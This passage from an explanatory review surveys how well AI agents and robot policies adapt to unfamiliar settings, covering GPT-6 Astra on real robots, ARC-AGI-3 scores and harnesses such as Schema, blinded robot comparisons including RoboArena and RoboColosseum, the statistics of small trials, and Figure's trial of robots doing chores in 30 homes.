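| Folding cloth (one robot) | 2 of 4 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |
| Finding and reaching things in a room (one robot) | 9 of 23 |

Success depended more on the task than on the robot. Astra could pick things up, which it would have failed to do if it had misunderstood the commands or the camera positions, so it could use several unfamiliar interfaces from a written description. Its failures with plugs suggest that precise contact was harder for it than understanding a new interface.

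Astra could also move a camera to get a better view. On a two-armed robot, the arm holding a flower blocked the view of the vase, so Astra moved the other arm until that arm's wrist camera showed the opening, and then put the flower in. On a one-armed robot, it never got a view of the opening and dropped the flower beside the vase. Recorded demonstrations rarely include movements made to get a better view, because the person steering the robot can look at the scene directly.

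A model can understand a format without working well in it. In simulation, Astra succeeded 15.6% of the time when it specified where the gripper should go, 18.1% when it gave a direction and a distance, and 9.7% when it had to set each joint angle. All three formats can move the same arm, but the first two are closer to how people describe movement in text. When Astra had training demonstrations to study, it wrote programs that convert between joint angles and gripper positions. These programs raised its success considerably in familiar tasks, but helped less as the tasks differed more from the demonstrations.

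The real-robot trials all gave Astra notes written by people who knew the robot, so they don't show whether it could work out an undocumented format. It might do this by moving one joint slightly and watching which number changes, much as Tang and Ha's network identifies its channels. A direct test would give Astra the same robot under three conditions: with correct notes, with no notes, and with notes that still describe the angles as radians after the software has switched to degrees.

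## Tests of learning on the spot in unfamiliar environments

If a robot's notes describe its joint angles in the wrong units, it could still succeed by detecting that its movements are having the wrong effects and correcting for them. This is in-context adaptation, which leaves the network's weights unchanged. It works only if the policy's input contains evidence of what has changed and the network learned in training how to use such evidence.

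### Training a network to improve with practice

Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind gave an early demonstration of this kind of learning in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many small tasks and saved everything each learner did as it went from clumsy to competent. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each action from the episodes that came before it. In one family of tasks, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a dark room, in a different place for each task. On new tasks, the transformer started badly and improved from episode to episode with no change to its weights. A network trained only on expert episodes did not improve in this way, since experts don't need to search.

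*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, describes AdA, an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a huge range of simulated 3D worlds. Hidden rules determined what happened when two objects touched. AdA got several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them, so using the first attempt to find out the rules could improve later ones. In new worlds it adapted within minutes, about as fast as people did.

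Both agents had learned to explore one family of tasks, and the researchers tested them on new tasks from that family. An agent that has learned to search dark rooms won't necessarily be good at working out how to use a dishwasher.

### Looking up the nearest example

Another approach is to give the policy a few demonstrations from the new environment and let it look things up in them. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built an agent called REGENT this way. At every step in a new game or robot task, REGENT does the following:

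1. It compares the current state with every state in the demonstrations and finds the most similar ones.
2. It puts those states into the network's input, along with the action the demonstrator took in each.
3. The network proposes an action based on these examples and the current state.
4. REGENT mixes this proposal with the action from the single most similar state.

The mixture depends on d, the distance between the current state and its nearest neighbour:

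π(s) = e^(−λd) · (neighbour's action) + (1 − e^(−λd)) · (network's proposal)

The constant λ sets how quickly the neighbour's weight falls with distance. If λ is 10, a neighbour at distance 0.01 gets about 90% of the weight and one at distance 0.2 gets about 14%. The network was trained with retrieved examples in other environments, so it needs no fine-tuning in a new one.

Sridhar and colleagues also tested a much simpler agent, which finds the most similar demonstrated state and copies its action. Although it has no trained policy, it was a strong baseline against the generalist agents of the time. As with Grachev and colleagues' result on LIBERO-Plus, a high score in a "new" environment may therefore mainly show that the demonstrations covered it. REGENT improved on the simpler agent, with a smaller network and much less training data than those generalist agents. It had more trouble with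 new robot bodies and with long games, where a few demonstrations leave many situations without a similar demonstrated state.

Generalist AI, which made GEN-0, says its later robot model GEN-1.5 can learn a task from one physical demonstration. Without knowing how many tasks the company tried, how often the robot succeeded and whether the training data included similar movements, it is impossible to tell whether the model learned the task from the demonstration or only recognised which familiar task to do.

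### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of small games made for it. Each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one of up to seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. It gets no demonstrations or instructions, so it has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

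In the public game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol that must match a target. Players have to discover that touching a certain marker rotates the symbol, that energy is limited, and that each refuelling station works only once. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

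The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless, except for basics such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They used no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and no conventions such as green for "go". They counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Levels after the tutorial also had to remain unsolved after a million random moves.

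The score, called relative human action efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from first-time human players. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. Only moves in the game count, so an agent is not penalized for thinking. The baseline is much more efficient than ordinary play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

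Anyone can play 25 of the games. For official scores, ARC Prize uses an unpublished "Semi-Private" set, although testing a commercial model means sending those games to the company's servers. The unpublished games seem harder. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July 2026, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones with the same official harness.

### From under 1% to 100%

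Frontier models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results ARC Prize released on December 4.

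| Model | Results published | Standard harness (%) | Harness that preserves reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The two columns differ mainly in memory. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward any notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the earlier part of a conversation when it gets too long.

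When OpenAI investigated Sol's low score, it found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. That left room for at most about 42 frames, if each of a frame's 4,096 cells takes one character. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

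According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores so that comparisons between companies are fair. That rule is sensible for comparing companies, but the second column is more useful for predicting what a deployed agent can do, since a company is unlikely to sell an agent that discards its plans after every move.

The September results depended a great deal on the model, so The Next Web's headline, "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model", overstates the harness's role. A harness that preserves a model's own reasoning adds no knowledge of the games, so the model still had to work out every rule. With similar memory settings, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the withheld games, while Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public ones.

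Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort also show the value of memory. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium up. In the standard test, more thinking per move partly made up for poor memory. It also reduced the total cost from about $48,000 at medium effort to $26,000 at the maximum, because Astra needed fewer moves.

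Open-source systems have also made progress. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, Faisal reports, using a system that can run offline.

### How Astra learned the rules

ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an ARC Prize post that gives an example from a game called s5i5. One of Astra's notes begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", which records the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of some mechanisms. Astra also noted what each control did.

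A note of the rules is much easier to keep than a series of 4,096-cell grids, and the model can use it directly. If the note records that one key gives the hub a quarter turn, Astra can plan three turns without trying them, which saves moves. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested.

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent competent at many long tasks must contain a model of its environment. In these games, Astra wrote down at least part of that model while playing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating". But he adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that too little is public about how the system works.

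It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that models did well on its two earlier benchmarks partly because they had trained on very similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A developer could also generate thousands of small grid games and train a model on them. If OpenAI did this, Astra would resemble AdA, an agent that has learned to explore one family of tasks. Astra would still have had to discover each withheld game's rules while playing, but its success would be weaker evidence of how it would do in other kinds of environment.

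### The same model with different harnesses

Most experiments on harnesses have used the public games, so their scores aren't comparable with the official ones. They are still useful for comparing harnesses with each other. These are results for GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort, with the same weights and the same 25 public games:

| Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3 |
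| Reasoning kept and old messages condensed | 38.3 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with files and a command line | 62.3 |
| Schema | 96.7 |

The last two figures come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*. Their harness, Schema, has the model write its understanding of a game as a program instead of prose. The program takes an observation o_t, an action a_t and its own record z_t of anything not currently visible, and predicts the next observation:

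(ô_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t)

The model then works in a loop:

1. It writes or revises P, which defines the objects in the game and what each action does to them.
2. The harness replays every move made so far and reports each one that P would have predicted wrongly.
3. The model chooses a target, such as winning the level or setting up a test of an uncertain rule. A search procedure looks for a series of moves that reaches the target inside P, which costs no moves in the real game.
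4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game does something P did not predict.

Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% with Anthropic's coding tool. With Schema, it finished all 25 games in 57% as many moves as the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use their knowledge.

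They also removed parts of Schema one at a time, testing Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games in which the human baseline used the most moves:

| Version of Schema | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3 |
| No search for plans | 59.2 |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4 |

Removing the last safeguard did the most damage. On one level of LS20, the agent assumed that refuelling stations could be reused. It made 42 more moves after the game first contradicted its model, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's moves came after a failed prediction within the same plan. A robot that executes long action chunks has a similar weakness, because it can also continue with a plan after receiving evidence that the plan is wrong.

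Schema's developers could study the public games while building it, so the result on ARC-AGI-3 alone might reflect a harness well suited to those games. An earlier web post, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, is even harder to interpret, because low-scoring games were rerun with another model or setting and the better score was kept. The later paper gives a separate score for each model and adds two other benchmarks, which show that the approach works in more than one type of game. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of 21 public games with Schema and 11 with the basic harness. In MazeBench, which required it to remember what it had learned over tens of thousands of moves, it matched the median of the top 50 human players.

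Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested whether a harness could help without being designed for a particular environment. The agent, built on Codex, used the same code for ARC-AGI-3, mazes and ordinary command-line jobs. Rodionov changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it was stuck. A simple script then resumed the same conversation and reminded the agent of its goal, without giving hints. These changes raised ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.37 to 7.29 points, depending on the model and its settings, and usually helped in the mazes, but made little consistent difference to the command-line jobs.

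The agent also spent more on computing, which may account for some of the gain. It still did worse than an agent designed for ARC-AGI-3, partly because it didn't reliably follow the instructions in its context for restarting after losing a game. When Rodionov had a script do the restarting, the general agent closed roughly 34–60% of the gap.

More experience did not always help. Rodionov gave agents seven tutorial mazes before the test maze. GPT-5.5 did worse after the tutorials. GPT-5.6 Sol did better at its second-highest effort setting, but the effects were smaller and mixed at its highest. A household robot that remembers its first week in a new home may therefore do no better in its second, unless it can pick out what matters from that memory.

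### Whether the games say anything about physical or high-stakes work

The games test whether an agent can find out how things work by acting, as the robot with the two levers did. A policy needs this ability in any domain its data didn't cover, which is the best reason to take these results seriously. In one way the games are harder than a kitchen, because their designers removed almost everything a model could have learned about from text, while a kitchen is full of objects with familiar uses.

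OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra has controlled unfamiliar robots using written notes. GPT-6.2 Astra leads a preview benchmark of how well language models plan and act in the physical world, with a score of 79, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

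However, learning is easier in the games than in a kitchen. One clear reason is that the same action in the same state always has the same result in the games, so a single test shows what that action does there. Suppose a robot has two ways of gripping a wet plate, one that works 95% of the time and another that works 85% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 140 attempts with each grip, and would drop around 28 plates in total. Schema's method of rejecting any program that contradicts a past observation would also need changing, because a robot's sensor readings vary even when nothing around it has changed.

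Nothing on the screen changes between moves in these games either, so an agent can think for ten minutes about a move or simulate thousands of alternatives, whereas a robot has only a fraction of a second to react when a plate slips. The ARC Prize Foundation chose to have the games wait for each move so that they would test reasoning and not reflexes.

For high-stakes work, the most worrying difference is that mistakes in these tests have such minor consequences. ARC-AGI-3 has an undo action, and a player who loses can start again. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that counting actions also accounts for risk, since fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards. But a move that breaks something counts the same as any other, so an agent can improve its score by taking a dangerous shortcut that usually works. In DiG-bench, where players lose lives for mistakes, GPT-6 Astra with Schema lost 34 lives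 over the 21 games at medium effort. That is far better than the 96 it lost with the basic harness and is acceptable in a game, but that many failures would not be acceptable from a robot handling medicines.

A perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures either. The 25 public games have 183 levels, and an agent that completes all of them could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1.6% on similar levels. This estimate assumes that the next level comes from the same collection.

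Marcus expects "loads of problems" in open-ended real-world tasks, and better results where a computer can check the answer. The results so far fit a slightly different division, in which learning on the spot works well when an agent can test its ideas with little effort, see clearly what happened and undo the damage. Some practical work is like this, such as learning an unfamiliar program on a copy of the data. Physical jobs are often only partly like this. A robot could learn which button opens an unfamiliar dishwasher by pressing each in turn, but inserting a plug also takes precise control, which Astra seems to lack, judging by its trials on real robots.

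## Blinded comparison trials

Most of the robot results described so far come from the companies and laboratories that built the policies. Such tests can mislead even when everyone is honest. Suppose an engineer compares a new policy for the table-clearing arm with last year's. The engineer places the plates by hand before each trial, and may put them slightly nearer the gripper when the new policy is about to run. The engineer has to decide whether a plate balanced on the rim of the tub counts as a success. If the old policy ran in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the light was different. The engineer also chose the tasks, probably after months of seeing which ones the new policy does well.

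In a blinded trial, the engineer doesn't know which policy is running, so they can't favour it, even by accident, when they place objects such as plates or score the results. Both policies start from the same layout and run one straight after the other, in random order, so that changes in the light don't consistently favour one of them. If outsiders run the trials in their own buildings, the developer no longer chooses the tasks and rooms.

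### A developer's blinded study

A developer can blind its own tests. At the Toyota Research Institute, the TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. The team's "large behavior models" (LBMs) learned from about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations. The real-world trials went like this:

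1. The team chose a starting layout and put the policies in a random order.
2. The tester saw a picture of the layout laid over the live camera image, and moved the objects until the two matched.
3. Each policy ran once, without the tester knowing which it was, and the tester restored the layout after each run.
4. The tester answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple.

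Each policy had 50 trials per task in each set of conditions, and the study reports 1,800 real-world trials. Other staff rechecked about 27% of a larger pool of nearly 2,700 trials, which included some from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the original testers about whether the policy had succeeded in 2.31% of the trials they checked. Scoring errors were therefore rare, at least when testers had precise questions to answer.

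The team fine-tuned the LBM on demonstrations of tasks missing from its training, such as setting a breakfast table or fitting a brake rotor to a bike, and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. The fine-tuned LBM did better overall. *Data from* (2026), the team's release of its raw results, lists 229 demonstrations of the breakfast task. When fine-tuned on 15% of them, about 34, the LBM beat the from-scratch network trained on all 229.

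The LBM did less well without fine-tuning. Even on tasks from its training data, it did about as well as the single-task policies in five of eight real-world comparisons and worse in three, though a data-processing error may have lowered its performance. The team left this version out of their main comparisons on unseen tasks because they did not expect it to succeed. They tested it on five unseen tasks in simulation and reported only partial progress. The study is good blinded evidence that broad training helps a policy learn a new task faster, but it provides little evidence that the policy can do a new task without fine-tuning.

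The team also made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, because trials can't show which of two policies is better if both always succeed or both always fail. The TRI LBM Team points out that a developer can easily raise or lower the absolute success rate by changing the task, so the differences between policies are more informative.

### RoboArena

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) ran trials at seven academic institutions, all using the same type of robot, a Franka arm with a standard set of cameras. A central server gave the evaluator two anonymous policies. The evaluator freely chose the scene and instruction, then ran both policies from closely matched starting positions, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100, and said which was better.

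To turn such preferences into a ranking, statisticians often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a rating θ:

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The probability is one half if the ratings are equal, and it rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. The RoboArena team added terms for task difficulty, since a task that both policies fail gives little evidence about which is better.

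The evaluators made 612 paired comparisons among seven policies. They also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials, to produce a reference ranking. The ranking from the paired comparisons agreed with this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. The reference ranking somewhat favours RoboArena because it uses RoboArena's own tasks. But the result fits the earlier finding about training, where a wide range of conditions mattered more than repetition.

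The policies worked fairly well with new viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds. They were most reliable at picking up and pushing objects, and at simple opening and closing, but often failed with tools, cloth or multi-step instructions. The strongest policy moved even when an evaluator told it to do nothing.

RoboArena has since become a public leaderboard. In June 2026, The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reported that a model from Spirit AI had scored 1,924 against 1,881 for Nvidia's. On the usual Elo scale, a 43-point lead means evaluators would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* adds that confidence in the ratings can be much lower now that there are so many policies and so few evaluators. A policy can also rank first while failing most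 of its tasks, because the ratings only measure how it compares with the others.

### RoboColosseum

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test over 41 days in September and October 2026, and reported success rates as well as rankings. Paid operators worked with robots at 124 sites in Singapore, Malaysia and China, including offices, libraries, homes, food courts and factories. The test covered five VLAs with public weights (GR00T N1.7, π0.5, MolmoAct2, G0.5 and LingBot-VLA v2) and three frontier agents (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7).

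The "Open Track" used a procedure much like RoboArena's. An operator made up a task with whatever objects were at hand, and two anonymous systems attempted it in turn. The track included 5,699 comparisons, each with its own task. No system had been trained for these tasks, though each VLA had been trained on data from the type of robot it was controlling. The room and the exact task were generally new to the VLAs.

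No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories, which ranged from picking up objects to handling cloth. The operators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks rated 1–4 and 0.4% on tasks rated 9–10. The category rates are lower than 30.7% because each category mixes easy and hard tasks. In failed attempts, average progress fell from 56.6% on the easiest tasks to 3.5% on the hardest, so the robots usually failed near the start of the hardest tasks.

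The operators recorded the difficulty ratings along with the results. Some may have rated a task as harder because they had just watched two robots fail at it, which would make the decline look steeper than it is.

Since every comparison used a different task, a simple average would reward a system that happened to get easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimated each system's ability θ and each task's difficulty β together:

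P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with the task in place of the opponent. The estimate of β falls if both systems complete a task and rises if both fail. The operators' ratings provide a starting estimate for tasks that only two systems attempted.

To check the rankings, the researchers repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. On the Franka arm and on YAM, a two-armed robot, both halves put a pair of systems in the same order roughly 85% of the time. On the SO-101, a small, inexpensive arm, they did so only 59% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Claude Opus 5.5's first place on the SO-101 is therefore weak evidence that it would rank first there again.

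### Frontier agents against VLAs

In 901 of the comparisons, a frontier agent and a VLA attempted the same task on the same robot. The agent made more progress in 394 and the VLA in 265, and they tied in 242. On average, the agents were 5.3 percentage points of progress ahead, but the gap varied widely between agents. Opus 5.5 led the VLAs it faced by 12.1 points and Astra led those it faced by 11.0, while Grok 4.7 trailed by 7.5.

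Opus and Astra led even though the VLAs had trained on data from these robots, while the agents had only a written description and no demonstrations. The physical trials may understate what the agents can do, because they limited the agents in ways a better harness could avoid. The agents could make at most 30 model calls per trial, used medium reasoning effort, kept images from only their two latest observations, and had to specify a position for every joint, the format in which Astra did worst in simulation.

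Blinding is also weaker in this comparison. An agent has to wait for a reply from a remote server before each movement, while a VLA moves much more smoothly, so an operator could probably often tell them apart. Recognizing the policy could do little to bias an operator's judgment of whether a drawer is shut, but it could have more effect on scores for partial progress.

The agents seem to do best where a task depends on understanding the instruction or the scene. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reports on RoboColiseum, a separate simulated test with a similar name, in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Four frontier models beat specialised policies there at following instructions and at spatial understanding. All four trailed a specialised policy on general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it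 to hold the handles.

Agents are also improving quickly. In Anthropic's own tests of its models on several robots, the combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. But newer models still struggle with skilled physical work. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a new test based on jobs such as making coffee.

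Among the VLAs, MolmoAct2 did best in all six categories of the Open Track. Several members of the RoboColosseum team also helped build MolmoAct2, and the VLAs' training data for the SO-101 and YAM came from datasets published with MolmoAct2. Blinding stops an operator from favouring a policy, but it can't correct for robots and data that happen to suit one competitor.

### The same policies after 100 demonstrations

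The "Fine-tune Track" used five fixed tasks for each robot and added the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid. The researchers fine-tuned each VLA from the general base version its developers had released, using the same 100 demonstrations per task. They recorded the demonstrations on the same robot and in the same place as the later tests. Each policy had 25 trials per task.

| Average success rate (%) | SO-101 | Franka | YAM (two arms) | G1 humanoid |
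|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.6 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 0 |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 49.6 | 0 |
| G0.5 | 40.0 | 16.0 | 75.2 | 0 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8 | 40.8 | 30.4 | 0 |

(Operators stopped GR00T's microwave trials and LingBot's drawer trials on the YAM early for safety, and the remaining trials count as failures.)

These rates are far above those in the Open Track, but they measure how well a policy learns a task from data that cover it. Even with such data, success on the same robot varied greatly by task and policy. On the Franka, LingBot-VLA v2 opened the drawer in all 25 trials but never put the marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder 22 times.

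No policy completed any of the humanoid tasks, which included carrying a box to a table and loading a washing machine. Average progress was between 13.3% and 23.2%. Many of these tasks began with walking forward, which earned a point.

The policies' ranking also changed from robot to robot. Kendall's W, a standard measure of agreement that equals 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.24. Four random orderings would give 0.25 on average, so in this small sample a policy's rank on one robot did little to predict its rank on another. Much of the disagreement comes from the humanoid, where the ranking depends entirely on partial progress. Without the humanoid, W is about 0.51, compared with 0.33 expected by chance. The tasks also differed between robots, so we can't attribute the disagreement to the robots' bodies alone.

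Success in the Open Track did not predict success after fine-tuning either. On the Franka, π0.5 came last of the five VLAs in the Open Track and first after fine-tuning. The two tracks used different tasks, scoring methods and starting versions of the policies, but a buyer who plans to record demonstrations should not choose a policy by its zero-shot ranking.

### What 25 trials can show

After fine-tuning, π0.5 completed all 25 trials on four tasks, including putting a mug on a coaster. That doesn't mean it never fails. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 25 successes in a row is p^25. To find the lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

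p^25 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.887

The true rate could therefore be as low as about 89%, using a one-sided 95% bound. At that rate, a robot that tried to put away ten mugs a day would fail about once a day. To show with the same bound that the rate is at least 99%, a robot would need 299 successes without a failure.

Comparing two policies also takes many trials. With 25 trials per policy and success rates near 50%, the true rates must differ by nearly 40 percentage points for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 trials per policy, as in the Toyota study, they must differ by about 28 points. A 10-point improvement over 20 trials is therefore very weak evidence that a new policy is better than an old one.

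The calculation also assumes that future trials resemble the past ones. All 25 mug trials took place in one office in Shenzhen, where the researchers had also recorded the demonstrations. As with the withheld games, more trials there would provide little evidence about performance elsewhere. One trial in each of 25 buildings would provide much more.

### Why the success rates are lower than developers' own

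Physical Intelligence reported success rates of 60–80% for π0.7 on unseen tasks, while no system in the Open Track exceeded 13% in any category. Averaging and task choice explain part of the gap. The Open Track includes tasks that almost no system could do, and developers have little reason to spend weeks testing those. But even on tasks rated 1–4, the average across all systems was only 30.7%, though the best system presumably did better.

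The robot hardware is probably not the main obstacle. The Franka, the YAM and even the cheap SO-101 could do many household tasks reliably with fine-tuned policies. The humanoid failed with every policy, but people had steered it through the same tasks by remote control to record the demonstrations, so it was physically capable of them.

Scoring explains some of the gap when a robot nearly finishes a task. MolmoAct2 at least almost closed a laptop in 24 of 25 trials but shut it completely in only seven, which gave it a progress score of 80% and a success rate of 28%. Reporting only the progress score would make the policy look far better. On the hardest tasks, failed attempts made so little progress that lenient scoring would barely raise the results. Success rates are also low in simulation, where results don't depend on a tired or strict operator. NVIDIA's leaderboard for a simulated benchmark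 lists π0-FAST with 98 successes in 420 trials and π0 with 27.

It is harder to tell how much depends on the models. π0.7 did not take part in RoboColosseum, and it may be better than the public VLAs that did. For example, it follows instructions much more reliably than π0.5, which should help a great deal when strangers make up the tasks. The results for π0.5 before and after fine-tuning suggest that many of its failures came from missing data rather than a general inability to control the arm, but the fine-tuning tasks may also have been easier. Nguyen and colleagues could easily check this by running the Open Track versions of the policies on the 15 fixed tasks for the three arms.

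The data can't show how much of the gap comes from developers' unblinded testing. To measure that, outside operators would have to repeat the π0.7 tests with the same robots, tasks and weights, without knowing which policy was running.

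## Reports from homes, roads and commercial use

Field reports can reveal a fault that appears once a month, which twenty-five attempts in one office would probably miss. In the field, robots work for much longer and in places nobody arranged for them. A company that leaves the table-clearing arm in 50 canteens for a year will find out how it copes with paper plates, spilled soup and a greasy camera lens, even if no engineer thought to test them.

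Field reports often give the number of successes without the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate the success rate. Suppose a company announces that its robot arms have cleared 200,000 plates in canteens. If staff had to pick up another 1,000 that the arms dropped or missed, the success rate is above 99%. If staff picked up another 100,000, it is 67%. Field reports also rarely compare the system with another one in the same places, and the company usually does the counting itself.

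### Figure's trial in 30 rented homes

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, has published one of the fuller field reports. In September 2026 its chief executive announced that robots using a model called Helix 2.5 were doing chores "without any new training" in 30 homes the company had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area (Adcock, 2026).

The robots had trained for these chores elsewhere, however. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), explains that "zero-shot" here refers to the homes and the objects. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a detailed account of Figure's write-up, reports that Figure fine-tuned one pretrained model separately for each of three chores. The three resulting policies kept the same weights in all 30 homes. The test toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the fine-tuning data. Figure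 checked this with an AI model and then with human reviewers.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without pretraining | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
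| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The robots got no credit for partly finished jobs. They had one minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind.

Requiring every item to be right lowers the scores considerably. If the items succeed or fail independently, a 40% chance of putting away all 14 toys means about a 94% chance for each toy, and a 62% chance of folding all four towels means about an 89% chance for each towel. The robot was therefore probably more reliable with a single toy than with a single towel, despite its lower score for toys.

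The trial also included a controlled comparison, which is rare in the field. Both versions had the same design, fine-tuning data and test conditions, but only Helix 2.5 was pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behaviour. The rise from 8% to 56% is good evidence that pretraining on such recordings can help a humanoid work in new homes.

No test chore made up more than 1.90% of Index, according to 腾讯科技, but that share could still include many hours of a chore such as towel-folding. Figure says Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, 1.90% of one day's recordings would be about 960 hours.

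Figure also pretrained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. The models' error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly as the data increased. Figure presents this as a scaling law, but Lin, Hu and colleagues found that lower prediction error doesn't always mean better performance on a real robot.

The effect of the unfamiliar homes on performance is harder to judge. The closest comparison is with Helix 02, an older model trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 had a similar success rate with half as much fine-tuning data. Many of its 183 failures might therefore have happened in a familiar home too, which would fit the π0.5 study of unseen homes. But the comparison is imperfect because the two models also differ in other ways.

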